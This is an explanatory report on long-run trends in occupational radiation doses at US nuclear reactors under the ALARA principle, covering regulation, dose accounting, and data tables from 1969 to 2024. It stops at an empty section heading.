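# Long-run trends in occupational radiation doses under ALARA programs

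## What ALARA requires and how workers' doses are counted

ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable", is a radiation protection principle that requires employers who work with radioactive material to keep people's doses as far below the legal limit as is reasonable, given cost and practicality. It has applied to US nuclear plants, hospitals and universities for about 50 years, and other countries have adopted it too, as McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. Over the same decades, US nuclear plants have reported their workers' doses to the government every year. Those records make it possible to check what a duty to keep reducing a risk achieves beyond what a fixed limit would, which is also a current question in regulating companies that develop artificial intelligence.

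### A limit, and a duty to go below it

Large doses of radiation damage tissue directly. This damage appears only above a certain dose, so a fixed limit below that dose prevents it. Radiation can also cause cancer. The risk rises with dose, and nobody has established a dose at which it is zero, so a limit can only cap it. Radiation protection therefore combines a dose limit that no worker may exceed in ordinary work with a duty to reduce doses further where that is reasonable.

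The US limit for workers is 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year to the whole body. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, last substantially revised its radiation standards in 1991. According to the NRC's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, it set the limit then so that a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-caused cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body, recommends a stricter limit of 2 rem a year averaged over five years, with no more than 5 rem in any single year. That would allow a worker 10 rem over five years, compared with 25 rem under the US limit. The NRC chose not to adopt the ICRP's limit in 1991, and later rejected its staff's 2012 recommendation to prepare the case for a lower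 limit.

The duty to go lower than the dose limits comes from section 20.1101(b) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Radiation protection programs*. A licensee (the holder of an NRC licence) "shall use, to the extent practical, procedures and engineering controls" based on sound radiation protection principles to achieve doses to workers and the public "that are as low as is reasonably achievable". The licensee must also review its radiation protection program at least once a year. The Code defines ALARA as making "every reasonable effort" to keep exposures as far below the limits as is practical. This wording developed over several decades and remains in force, but the NRC proposed in July 2026 to remove it (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026, *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*). The NRC plans a final rule for February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation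 Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

The rule sets no target dose or required rate of improvement. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) denied three petitions against its radiation standards in 2021, it explained that a licensee complies if it has taken reasonable measures to track exposures and, where necessary, reduce them. The licensee does not have to show that doses are at an absolute minimum or that it has used every possible method to reduce them. Two similar plants can therefore report quite different doses and both comply, and a plant does not break the rule just because its doses stop falling. Deciding what is reasonable takes judgement, which NRC guidance supports by giving a money value to each unit of dose avoided.

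The ICRP calls the same duty optimisation. It is one of three principles in the ICRP's 2007 recommendations, along with justification, which requires that a use of radiation do more good than harm, and limitation. Optimisation means keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of each person's dose as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and societal factors into account. The best dose in this sense is often higher than the lowest a plant could reach, because past some point a further reduction costs more than it is worth.

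### Why a dose below the limit still matters

The case for reducing doses below the limit rests on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. Under this model, cutting one worker's dose from 2 rem to 1 rem averts as much risk as cutting another's from the 5 rem limit to 4 rem. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) links the model to ALARA, reasoning that if harm is proportional to dose and has no safe threshold, exposure should be as low as is reasonably achievable.

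If doses under 1 rem were instead harmless, spending money to cut a worker's dose from 0.5 rem to 0.1 would produce no health benefit. The argument for ALARA depends less on the exact slope of the line relating dose to harm. Many risk estimates apply a correction, called the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor, that assumes less harm per unit of dose at low doses. This reduces the benefit of each avoided rem but does not eliminate it.

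Scientists dispute whether the straight line holds at low doses, because below about 10 rem ordinary variation in cancer rates increasingly hides any effect of radiation, and cells may repair or adapt to some of the damage. The NRC nevertheless reaffirmed the model in 2026 as the most appropriate basis for protection, since no agreed alternative is ready for regulatory use.

### Units, sums and averages

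A rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological effect. Most countries use the sievert instead. One rem is 0.01 sievert, or 10 millisieverts (mSv). For scale, the average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

Collective dose is the sum of the doses of all workers in a group, in person-rem. A crew's collective dose is 1 person-rem whether ten workers receive 0.1 rem each or one worker receives 1 rem and the others receive none. Under the LNT model, the expected number of extra cancers is the same in both cases, because adding up k × D over all the workers gives k times the collective dose. The risk to individual workers is very different, however, and the average dose per exposed worker reflects this, at 0.1 rem in the first case and 1 rem in the second.

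The average measurable dose is the collective dose divided by the number of workers whose recorded dose was above zero. It is 0.1 rem for the first crew and 1 rem for the second. Leaving out the zeros makes a large difference because plants give dosimeters to many people who never receive a detectable dose. In 2024, US reactors submitted 122,389 individual records, of which 70,307 showed no measurable dose. The average was 0.04 rem across all records and 0.09 rem across those with a measurable dose, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's latest annual report, *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*.

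### Where reactor workers receive their dose

American nuclear power plants use two types of reactor. In a boiling-water reactor (BWR), water boils inside the reactor and the steam goes straight to the turbine, carrying radioactivity with it. A pressurized-water reactor (PWR) keeps the water that touches the fuel in a closed loop under high pressure. That loop heats water in a second loop to make the steam, so the turbine stays largely free of radioactivity. Workers at BWRs have more contaminated equipment to maintain, and their doses are higher. In 2024 the collective dose averaged 95 person-rem per reactor at 31 BWRs and 32 person-rem per reactor at 62 PWRs.

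Workers at both types of reactor receive most of their dose during outages, when the reactor is shut down for refuelling, inspection or repair. To refuel, crews remove the reactor vessel's head and move spent fuel to a storage pool. Plants usually schedule maintenance and inspections for the same weeks, so many more people than usual work in radiation areas, often close to pipes and valves with radioactive deposits inside.

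Outages greatly affect a single plant's collective dose. Shearon Harris, a PWR in North Carolina, had no outage days in 2023 and a collective dose of 0.3 person-rem. In 2024 it refuelled for 33 days, and its collective dose rose to 19.7 person-rem. At River Bend, a BWR in Louisiana, the collective dose fell from 293 person-rem in a year with 148.5 outage days to 27 person-rem in a year with none.

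The number of outage days is only a rough guide to collective dose. Grand Gulf, a BWR in Mississippi, was down for 15.8 days in 2023 because of equipment failures and had a collective dose of 17 person-rem. In 2024 it had 42.6 outage days and 171 person-rem, about ten times the dose for less than three times the days. Across all PWRs, outage days rose by 25 percent between those two years, while collective dose rose by only 1 percent. What crews do during an outage and how radioactive the equipment is probably matter at least as much as how long the outage lasts. A single year's dose is also a poor measure of a plant's trend, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares plants using three-year averages.

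### From the dosimeter to the national database

Each worker's dose figure starts with a dosimeter, a small device worn to measure radiation from outside the body. Plants must monitor any adult likely to receive more than a tenth of the annual limit from external sources, and anyone who enters an area of high radiation. Many also monitor visitors and office staff. The plant adds to the dosimeter reading an estimate of the dose from any radioactive material the worker has inhaled or swallowed. At reactors this internal dose is tiny, 0.26 person-rem out of 4,903 in 2024.

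By April 30 each year, the plant sends the NRC each monitored person's record for the previous calendar year. The records go into the Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS), a database at the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education in Tennessee. NRC staff and contractors analyse them and publish the annual report. The NRC also uses the data to plan its inspections, and workers can request their own dose histories.

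The series goes back to 1969, but until 1994 plants reported only how many workers fell into each dose range, not their individual doses. Analysts sometimes had to estimate the collective dose by multiplying the number of workers in each range by the range's midpoint. This could overstate the total by roughly 10 percent, because workers tend to cluster towards the lower end of a range. The older figures also left out internal dose, though this makes little difference for reactors. These changes in counting may explain a small drop across 1994, but not a fall by half.

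The dose figures are the plants' own readings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not estimate their measurement error, because plants do not have to supply the information it would need to do so.

### Workers who appear more than once

Contractors who travel from plant to plant do much of the outage work. Each plant reports only the dose a worker received on its own site, so a transient worker (someone monitored at two or more facilities in one year) appears in the raw data as several people.

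Take a contractor who works four outages and receives 0.4 rem at each. The raw data show four workers with 0.4 rem. In reality there is one worker with 1.6 rem. The collective dose is 1.6 person-rem on either count, since every rem enters the sum once. But the raw head count is four times too high, the average is four times too low, and a person with a fairly high dose has vanished from the upper end of the distribution. The NRC corrects for this by matching identification numbers and merging each person's records. For commercial reactors in 2024 the correction had these effects:

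| | As plants reported | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 122,389 | 81,608 |
| People with a measurable dose | 52,082 | 35,720 |
| Collective dose (person-rem) | 4,903 | 4,903 |
| Average measurable dose (rem) | 0.094 | 0.137 |
| People with 1 rem or more | 113 | 374 |

The last row changes most. Anyone relying on the raw data would miss more than two-thirds of the workers who received at least 1 rem. The merged average is still under 3 percent of the legal limit, so most reactor workers receive doses far below it.

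### Three measures and what each can hide

Three measures together give a fair picture of whether doses fell, and for whom. Collective dose per reactor comes closest to the total harm that the LNT model predicts, and double counting does not affect it. It does not show how the dose is distributed among workers, as the two crews with 1 person-rem each illustrate. It also does not adjust for how much electricity the reactor produced. An average across both reactor types would fall if several BWRs closed, even if no remaining plant had improved. The average also excludes permanently closed reactors and the dose from dismantling them.

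Average measurable dose describes the typical exposed worker, but a plant can lower it by adding people who receive very small doses. If nine workers with 0.01 rem each join one worker with 1 rem, the collective dose rises from 1 to 1.09 person-rem, while the average falls from 1 to 0.109 rem. Low doses are common in real workforces too. In the merged data for 2024, nearly two-thirds of reactor workers with a measurable dose had received less than 0.1 rem. The average can also rise when conditions improve, if a plant eliminates the doses of its most lightly exposed workers.

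The numbers of workers in the high-dose bands, here 1 rem or more and 2 rem or more, show how doses are changing for the people at most risk. In 2024, after merging, 374 reactor workers received at least 1 rem. Of these, 17 received at least 2 rem, the ICRP's recommended limit for the yearly average, and none reached 3 rem. Managers can lower these counts by rotating more people through the same job, but this spreads the total dose without reducing it and may add to it, since each extra worker must enter and leave the radiation area. The top band is now so small that its count varies widely from year to year. It fell from 39 workers in 2023 to 17 in 2024, when BWRs spent 21 percent fewer hours refuelling.

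## Doses at US reactors from 1969 to 1993

The average collective dose at a US reactor rose from 178 person-rem in 1969 to 791 in 1980, stayed above 700 through 1984, and then fell to 244 by 1993. Under federal policy, plants were expected to keep doses as low as practicable (later worded "as low as reasonably achievable") for almost all of that time, including about a decade when doses rose and about a decade when they fell.

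*Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors 1983* (Brooks 1985) compiled the figures for 1969 to 1972 from plants' operating reports and special requests to their owners. The later figures in this table come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report for 1995, which slightly revised some earlier figures.

| Year | Reactors | Person-rem per BWR | Person-rem per PWR | Person-rem per reactor, both types |
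|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 7 | 195 | 165 | 178 |
| 1970 | 10 | 127 | 684 | 350 |
| 1971 | 13 | 255 | 307 | 280 |
| 1972 | 18 | 286 | 464 | 365 |
| 1973 | 24 | 380 | 783 | 582 |
| 1974 | 33 | 507 | 345 | 414 |
| 1975 | 44 | 701 | 318 | 475 |
| 1976 | 52 | 559 | 460 | 502 |
| 1977 | 57 | 828 | 396 | 570 |
| 1978 | 64 | 611 | 424 | 497 |
| 1979 | 67 | 733 | 516 | 597 |
| 1980 | 68 | 1,136 | 578 | 791 |
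| 1981 | 70 | 980 | 652 | 774 |
| 1982 | 74 | 940 | 578 | 705 |
| 1983 | 75 | 1,056 | 592 | 753 |
| 1984 | 78 | 1,004 | 552 | 708 |
| 1985 | 82 | 709 | 424 | 525 |
| 1986 | 90 | 645 | 384 | 471 |
| 1987 | 96 | 522 | 370 | 421 |
| 1988 | 102 | 529 | 335 | 400 |
| 1989 | 107 | 432 | 287 | 336 |
| 1990 | 110 | 426 | 285 | 333 |
| 1991 | 111 | 324 | 223 | 257 |
| 1992 | 110 | 360 | 219 | 266 |
| 1993 | 108 | 330 | 199 | 244 |

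In the early years there were so few reactors that repairs at one plant could change the average dose considerably. Four PWRs averaged 684 person-rem in 1970, and six averaged 307 the year after. The average capacity of reactors also rose, from 247 megawatts in 1969 to 702 in 1978, and a larger reactor generally has more equipment to maintain. Workers received about 1 person-rem for each megawatt-year of electricity (one megawatt of output sustained for a year) in both 1969 and 1978, although the figure came close to 2 in 1970 and 1973. By 1980 it had risen to 1.85.

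The fleet's collective dose peaked in 1983 at about 56,500 person-rem, an average of 753 per reactor. That average is probably a little low, because five of the 75 reactors counted had not run for years. Dividing the total by the other 70 gives 807, an upper bound because the idle reactors accounted for some of the dose.

### An advisory duty until 1994

The idea of reducing doses further than the limit requires is older than the dose records. In 1954 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a US expert body, recommended keeping exposure "at the lowest possible level in all cases", according to the Health Physics Society, the professional association for radiation protection specialists. No regulator enforced this advice.

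The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, introduced "as low as practicable" into federal regulation in December 1970. The phrase applied to radioactive releases from reactors into the environment and did not yet cover workers' doses. The commission extended the concept to its general radiation standards in 1971, but ALARA "was not a regulatory requirement" at that point, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission radiation protection policy and opportunities* (2019). The NRC took over civilian regulation in January 1975 and changed the phrase to "as low as is reasonably achievable" that year. This probably made little practical difference, because under both versions plants were to weigh the state of technology and the cost of improvements against the benefits.

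Under the mid-1970s version of the regulation, which the Health Physics Society quotes, licensees "should" make every reasonable effort to keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable, in addition to complying with the requirements. The dose limits were among those requirements, but the word "should" made the effort to go below them a recommendation.

Plants still had reasons to take the recommendation seriously. From 1974 they had to report each year how many workers fell into each dose range, and regulators also began requiring them to break down collective dose by type of work. According to the preface to Brooks's report on 1983, NRC staff used the data to judge whether ALARA efforts were working, to help decide how often to inspect, and often to inform licensing decisions. A plant with high doses could therefore expect more regulatory attention, even if it had broken no rule.

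The 1991 revision of the standards made dose-reduction programs compulsory. NRC commissioner Curtiss (1990) voted for the revision in *Transmittal of Revised Part 20*, and according to the papers attached to the vote, the proposal would "require that licensees have programs" for ALARA. The final rule, published on May 21, 1991, replaced "should" with "shall", which remains in the Code of Federal Regulations. The draft gave plants until January 1993 to comply, but an August 1992 amendment moved the deadline to January 1, 1994 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1998). Plants could adopt the new rules before then but were not required to.

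The wording therefore explains neither the rise nor the fall in doses. Doses rose while ALARA was advisory, and they began to fall while it was still advisory and its text had not changed. By 1990, the year before the final rule, the average had dropped 56 percent from its 1983 level. Some plants may have acted early because they expected the binding rule, which the NRC had proposed in January 1986. But the steepest one-year fall after 1983, 26 percent, came in 1985, before the proposal was published.

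The advisory duty may still have had an effect. Doses might have risen further without it, and no comparable US fleet operated under limits alone.

### Why doses rose

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling and part of its core melted. The NRC responded with new requirements for safety systems, and plants across the country spent years modifying equipment, much of it in radiation areas, to meet them.

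The rise in doses closely matches the timing of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Brooks (1981), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors 1979*, reported an average collective dose of 593 person-rem per reactor for that year (later revised to 597). The fleet's collective dose rose by about 25 percent in 1979 and the number of workers with a measurable dose by about 40 percent, although the count included only three more reactors. The collective dose rose by another 35 percent in 1980.

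Most of the increase came from more people working in radiation areas. Between 1978 and 1980, the number of workers with a measurable dose rose from 718 to 1,181 per reactor, while their average dose fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67 rem. (These counts include some transient workers more than once.) This is consistent with plants taking on much more work under roughly the same conditions as before. A limit on each worker's dose does little to restrain the total, because a plant with twice as much work can hire twice as many people and keep each of them below 5 rem.

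Operating records show that reactor output also fell, which usually means more time in outages. Reactors produced 72 percent of the electricity they could have in 1978 and 60 percent in 1980. Output then stayed near 61 percent of capacity until 1987, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission linked to work on safety systems and the new regulations.

Even so, the NRC was cautious about blaming the accident. In 1985 Brooks wrote only that "one might wonder" whether the fluctuations reflected the accident's impact, and the agency's report on 1995 still described this only as a possibility. Nobody had separated retrofit doses from other maintenance doses, so the evidence consists of the timing and the kind of increase.

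Plants also did plenty of other maintenance, including steam generator repairs. In a PWR, water from the reactor passes through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators and heats the water in a second loop. Workers can repair corroded tubes by sleeving, which means fitting a smaller tube inside the damaged one. They do this work at some of the most radioactive equipment in the plant. Brooks found that the PWRs with both high collective doses and high doses per unit of electricity in the early 1980s had generally been doing extensive sleeving.

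Stress corrosion was cracking the stainless steel pipes that circulate water through BWRs, and during the early 1980s owners inspected the pipes, reinforced welds and in some cases replaced whole sections. This work may partly explain why the average annual dose per BWR stayed above 900 person-rem from 1980 to 1984, though how much it added is uncertain. BWR doses fell by 29 percent in 1985, but PWR doses fell by 23 percent in the same year, so some cause common to both types must also have contributed.

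In 1983 the median dose was about 500 person-rem for PWRs and 1,100 for BWRs, close to the averages, so high doses were not confined to a few troubled plants.

Another possible cause is inexperience, since the fleet was young and its crews were still learning to maintain radioactive equipment efficiently. This is plausible for the industry as a whole, but comparing plants gives it little support. Brooks noted that the plants with the lowest doses were usually the newer ones, whereas inexperience at individual plants would tend to make doses higher at newer plants. Doses probably rose as plants aged, because radioactive deposits built up in the pipes and more parts needed repair. If so, doses would have risen somewhat in the early 1980s even without the accident.

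### Why doses fell after 1983

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggested that doses had fallen because utilities had finished most of the tasks that followed from the Three Mile Island accident, were making more effort to avoid exposure, and in most cases had set up programs to share information about jobs, techniques and doses.

The end of the retrofits is the easiest of these to see in the data. After most of the mandated repairs were complete, reactors' output rose from 62 percent of capacity in 1987 to 75 percent in 1993. Less time in shutdown meant that workers spent less time near radioactive equipment. Plants also had more electricity to sell, which gave them a commercial reason to shorten outages regardless of regulation.

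Between 1983 and 1993, the number of workers per reactor with a measurable dose fell by 22 percent, from 1,142 to 888, while their average dose fell by 59 percent, from 0.66 to 0.27 rem. Most of the improvement therefore came from smaller doses per worker. The end of extra work, by contrast, should mainly have reduced the number of people exposed, just as its arrival had increased it.

Doses fell most among the most heavily exposed workers. After merging the records of transient workers, the NRC counted 8,486 people who received 2 rem or more in 1983 and 719 in 1993. The share of the collective dose from individual doses above 1.5 rem fell from 60 percent to 22 percent over the same period. The number of exposed workers per reactor also fell, so rotating more people through each job cannot explain these declines.

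New reactors also helped to lower the average dose per reactor. The number of reactors counted grew from 75 in 1983 to 108 in 1993, and newer plants tended to have lower doses. The two reactors at Limerick in Pennsylvania, which began commercial operation in 1986 and 1990, averaged 119 person-rem a year each between 1991 and 1995. Oyster Creek in New Jersey, a BWR like them but dating from 1969, averaged 638. New reactors cannot explain the fall in the fleet's total dose, however, because they add to it. The total fell by 53 percent over the decade, from about 56,500 to 26,400 person-rem, and only a few reactors left the count, so most of the fall must have happened at plants that were already running in 1983.

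The changes those plants made are harder to document than the result. Many appointed ALARA staff and set up committees to review high-dose jobs before crews began them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities founded in 1979 in response to the accident, compared plants' collective doses and set goals for reducing them. Managers whose plants ranked near the bottom had to explain this to their peers, which may well have put more pressure on them than the advisory sentence in the regulations. With NRC funding, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York ran an ALARA center that gathered research on dose reduction and circulated it to plants.

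These efforts are consistent with the agency's account of more attention to doses and more sharing of methods, and with the fall in the average worker's dose, which the end of the retrofits does not explain well. How much each effort contributed is unknown, because they overlapped in time and every US nuclear utility belonged to INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

The NRC was more willing to credit ALARA. Its report on 1995 took the downward trend since 1983 as a sign that plants were successfully carrying out dose reduction. The draft rule attached to Curtiss's vote went further and said that average doses were well below the limits because ALARA was practiced. It added that about 97 percent of workers at power plants and in three other high-exposure industries had received less than 2 rem in 1987. These low doses are weak evidence for the principle, because average doses were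 already well below the limit in 1973, before ALARA had its current name and while doses per reactor were still rising. The average reactor worker with a measurable dose received 0.94 rem that year, less than a fifth of the present annual limit. The fall after 1983 is better evidence that deliberate effort worked, though the effect appeared in collective doses only after a decade of advisory policy.

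### The rate of decline depends on the starting year

The average dose fell from 753 person-rem in 1983 to 203 in 1994, the first year of the binding rule. (The NRC originally published 199 for 1994 and later revised it.) This is equivalent to a constant decline of about 11 percent a year. Starting in 1983 makes the decline look fast because doses were then close to their peak.

| Starting year | Average dose that year (person-rem per reactor) | Average yearly decline to 1994 |
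|---|---|---|
| 1978, the last full year before the accident | 497 | 5.4% |
| 1983, the year of the highest fleet total | 753 | 11.2% |
| 1987, when plants had completed most mandated repairs | 421 | 9.9% |

Measuring from 1978 halves the rate of decline. The average fell by 550 person-rem between 1983 and 1994, but the first 256 person-rem only returned it to its level before the accident. This suggests that roughly 47 percent of the fall came from the end of a temporary burden. The rate from 1978 could be lower still, because the collective doses for 1973 to 1980 are midpoint estimates. If the 1978 figure is overstated by 10 percent, the rate drops to 4.9 percent.

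On the other hand, 1978 may be too demanding a baseline. Plants were ageing, and their doses would probably have risen gradually without the accident, so returning to the 1978 level may itself have taken some effort. Measuring the decline from 1987 avoids most of this problem. By then the average was already below its pre-accident level and most of the mandated work was complete, yet doses kept falling by nearly 10 percent a year for another seven years. New low-dose reactors contributed little to the decline, since the fleet grew only from 96 to 109.

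## Doses at US reactors from 1994 to 2024

The average collective dose at a US reactor fell from 203 person-rem in 1994 to 53 in 2024, a drop of 74 percent. It had already reached 54 by 2016, and since then it has moved between 52 and 65 without a clear trend. These figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) March 2026 report. In July 2026, the 2024 data were still the latest listed on the NRC's web page for the series, *Annual Report on Occupational Radiation Exposure, NUREG-0713*.

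| Year | Reactors | Person-rem per BWR | Person-rem per PWR | Person-rem per reactor, both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 107 | 327 | 137 | 203 |
| 2004 | 104 | 156 | 71 | 100 |
| 2014 | 100 | 109 | 51 | 71 |
| 2016 | 99 | 98 | 31 | 54 |
| 2019 | 96 | 105 | 27 | 53 |
| 2023 | 92 | 116 | 32 | 60 |
| 2024 | 93 | 95 | 32 | 53 |

### When the fall stopped

A single year's average can be misleading because US reactors generally refuel every 18 or 24 months, so the number of outages differs from year to year. The average for PWRs, for example, fell from 56 person-rem to 35 in 2013, then rose to 51 in 2014. Three-year averages smooth out most of this variation. The periods in the next table are unevenly spaced, so the last column gives the change per year.

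| Period | Both types (person-rem per reactor) | BWRs | PWRs | Yearly change since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–96 | 191 | 280 | 145 | |
| 1998–2000 | 126 | 183 | 97 | −9.9% |
| 2004–06 | 105 | 157 | 79 | −3.0% |
| 2010–12 | 81 | 133 | 55 | −4.2% |
| 2013–15 | 70 | 119 | 43 | −4.9% |
| 2016–18 | 59 | 109 | 34 | −5.4% |
| 2019–21 | 54 | 103 | 30 | −3.1% |
| 2022–24 | 56 | 104 | 32 | +1.2% |

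At first doses kept falling almost as fast as they had between 1983 and 1994. The average fell by 77 person-rem between 1994 and 1998, about half of the total drop over the 30 years. The decline then slowed to about 4 percent a year and stayed near that rate until 2016–18. If that rate had continued, the average for 2022–24 would have been about 46 person-rem instead of 56.

A straight line fitted to the nine yearly values from 2016 to 2024 falls by 0.4 person-rem a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 1.0. The data are therefore consistent with no change or a slow decline, but not with the earlier, faster decline, which averaged 3.8 person-rem a year between 2004–06 and 2016–18.

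As with the earlier decline, the trend depends on the starting year. A trend line starting in 2017, when the average was unusually high at 65 person-rem, falls by 0.8 person-rem a year, while one starting in 2019 rises by 0.7. Doses therefore began to vary around a steady level sometime between 2016 and 2019, but the yearly figures do not allow a more exact date.

### PWRs levelled off before BWRs

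PWRs had reached roughly their present level by 2016, when they averaged 31 person-rem. They fell to a low of 27 in 2019, returned to 31 in 2020 and averaged 32 in each of the next four years. Their total collective dose varied by less than 2 percent between 2021 and 2024.

BWR doses kept falling for a few more years, to 95 person-rem in 2020, and have since ranged from 95 to 116. They tend to be higher every other year, averaging about 112 in the odd years from 2017 to 2023 and about 100 in the even years from 2016 to 2024. This is probably because many BWRs refuel every two years and more of them do so in odd years. It is therefore safer to compare years two apart. Doses rose from 108 in 2021 to 116 in 2023 but fell from 100 in 2022 to 95 in 2024.

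Four-year averages can fully remove the two-year cycle, unlike three-year averages, which always contain either two odd years or two even ones. For both reactor types together, the four-year averages were 66 person-rem for 2013–16, 57 for 2017–20 and 56 for 2021–24, which confirms the plateau.

BWR doses have stopped falling before. They averaged 158 person-rem in 2001–03 and 157 in 2004–06, then fell by another third over the next 15 years. PWR doses kept falling during that plateau, so it did not show in the combined average. The present plateau covers both reactor types, but the later decline in BWR doses is a reason not to assume that the present plateau is permanent.

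Reactor closures changed the mix of reactor types too little to distort the combined average much. BWRs made up 35 percent of the reactors in 1994 and 33 percent in 2024. With the 1994 mix, the 2024 average would be less than 1 person-rem higher. Closures could still have lowered the averages within each type if the plants that shut down had higher doses than those that stayed open. The fleet totals do not distinguish that effect from improvement at the remaining plants.

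### Smaller doses until 2012, fewer workers since

Collective dose can fall because fewer workers are exposed or because their average measurable dose is smaller. In these figures, which count each transient worker once, the two factors have alternated in reducing it since 1994.

| | 1994 | 2012 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with a measurable dose | 70,884 | 58,282 | 35,720 |
| Average measurable dose (rem) | 0.304 | 0.138 | 0.137 |
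| Collective dose (person-rem) | 21,534 | 8,035 | 4,903 |

(The agency's table of doses per reactor has a slightly higher total for 1994, 21,672 person-rem. The difference is less than 1 percent.)

Between 1994 and 2012 the collective dose fell by 63 percent. The number of exposed workers fell by 18 percent and the average dose fell by 55 percent, so most of the reduction came from smaller doses per worker. This continued the pattern of the previous decade.

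After 2012 the collective dose fell by another 39 percent, but the number of exposed workers fell by the same proportion, so the average dose per exposed worker was almost exactly the same in 2024 as in 2012. In between, it ranged from 0.122 rem in 2016 to 0.161 rem in 2023. The average per worker therefore stopped falling around 2012, several years before the average per reactor levelled off.

In the plants' raw records, which are not corrected for transient workers, the average measurable dose appears to have kept falling, from 0.101 rem in 2012 to 0.094 in 2024. The raw and corrected trends differ because contractors now divide their year among more plants. Exposed workers averaged 1.17 plant records each in 1994, 1.36 in 2012 and 1.46 in 2024.

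The distribution of doses changed in the first period and kept nearly the same shape in the second:

| Yearly dose (rem) | Workers in 1994 | Workers in 2012 | Workers in 2024 | Change 1994–2012 | Change 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable, below 0.10 | 29,847 | 36,990 | 22,805 | +24% | −38% |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 14,841 | 11,943 | 7,166 | −20% | −40% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 11,716 | 5,904 | 3,634 | −50% | −38% |
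| 0.50 to 0.75 | 6,124 | 1,962 | 1,277 | −68% | −35% |
| 0.75 to 1.0 | 3,586 | 774 | 464 | −78% | −40% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,222 | 672 | 357 | −84% | −47% |
| 2.0 or more | 548 | 37 | 17 | −93% | −54% |

Up to 2012, the higher the dose band, the more it shrank, and the lowest band grew, as would be expected if plants were making the most radioactive jobs less radioactive and workers were moving into lower bands. From 2012 to 2024, every band below 1 rem shrank by 35 to 40 percent. The two highest bands shrank somewhat more, but unusually few workers were in them in 2024.

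The number of workers fell partly because the fleet shrank. The NRC counted 104 reactors in 2012 and 93 in 2024, after a series of closures and the addition of Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee and Vogtle 3 in Georgia. If the number of exposed workers per reactor had stayed the same, 11 fewer reactors would have meant about 6,200 fewer workers, a little over a quarter of the actual drop of about 22,600. Most of the rest came from a fall in exposed workers per reactor, from 765 in 2012 to 560 in 2024 according to the plants' own records. Greater sharing of contractors among plants accounts for the remainder.

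As the workforce shrank, the collective dose per reactor fell from 77 to 53 person-rem, which is a gain under the LNT model. But the people who still do radiation work at reactors receive about the same individual dose as their predecessors did in 2012.

Even the number of workers has now stopped falling. It dropped to about 35,000 in 2021 and has stayed close to that since. Between 2017–20 and 2021–24, the number of exposed workers per reactor fell 11 percent, from 426 to 379, while their average dose rose 10 percent, from 0.134 to 0.148 rem, so the collective dose per reactor barely changed.

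The average may have risen because plants stopped sending some lightly exposed people into radiation areas, which would raise it without adding to anyone's dose. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of workers with high doses also rose.

### The most exposed workers

In 1994, 548 reactor workers received 2 rem or more. The number rose to 730 in 1995, then fell to 201 by 2004 and 17 by 2024. The number who received at least 1 rem fell from 4,770 in 1994 to 1,391 in 2004 and 374 in 2024. Both numbers fell much more steeply than collective dose, and these declines reduced the risk for the most exposed workers.

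No reactor worker in the merged data received more than the legal limit of 5 rem in any of the 31 years. Only four people reached 4 rem, the last in 2002, and nobody has reached 3 rem since 2018. Plants may reduce doses partly to keep a margin under the limit, but that motive should weaken once nearly everyone receives less than half of it, and by 1994 more than 99 percent of exposed workers were already below 2 rem. The limit alone therefore does not explain the later fall well, and ALARA, commercial incentives and comparison between plants may also have contributed.

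The number of workers receiving at least 1 rem has risen recently, however, from an average of 476 a year in 2017–20 to 574 a year in 2021–24, even though the workforce shrank. The 2023 count was 771, the highest since 2011. The total number receiving 2 rem or more rose from 50 in the first four-year period to 99 in the second.

So few people receive 2 rem or more that a few bad outages could account for much of the doubling, since workers on one difficult repair tend to receive high doses together. The 2024 figures were also low in both bands. But the count of people at 2 rem or more was 18 in 2013 and has gone up and down since, so the drop from 548 to 17 does not show that high doses are still falling toward zero.

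### Dose per unit of electricity

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also divides the fleet's collective dose by the electricity the fleet produced. This ratio fell from 0.29 person-rem per megawatt-year in 1994 to 0.06 in 2016 and has stayed between 0.05 and 0.07 since. From 1994 to 2024 it fell 81 percent, more than the 74 percent fall in collective dose per reactor, because fewer reactors produced 19 percent more electricity.

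These figures slightly understate the improvement in dose per unit of electricity. Through 1996 the NRC used gross output, which includes the electricity a plant consumes itself, and this made the earlier values slightly lower. From 1997 it used net output.

Higher output explains part of the early fall in dose per megawatt-year. Reactors produced 79 percent of the electricity they could have in 1994 and 91 percent in 2001. Since 2004 the figure has stayed between 87 and 94 percent, leaving little room for further gains from running reactors for more of the year. The dose per megawatt-year still fell by about half between 2004 and 2016, and nearly all of that drop came from lower doses.

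Higher electricity output does not explain why the average dose per reactor stopped falling. Output per reactor rose by only 3 percent between 2016 and 2024, and the dose per unit of electricity levelled off at the same time as the dose per reactor.

### The NRC's reading of the trend

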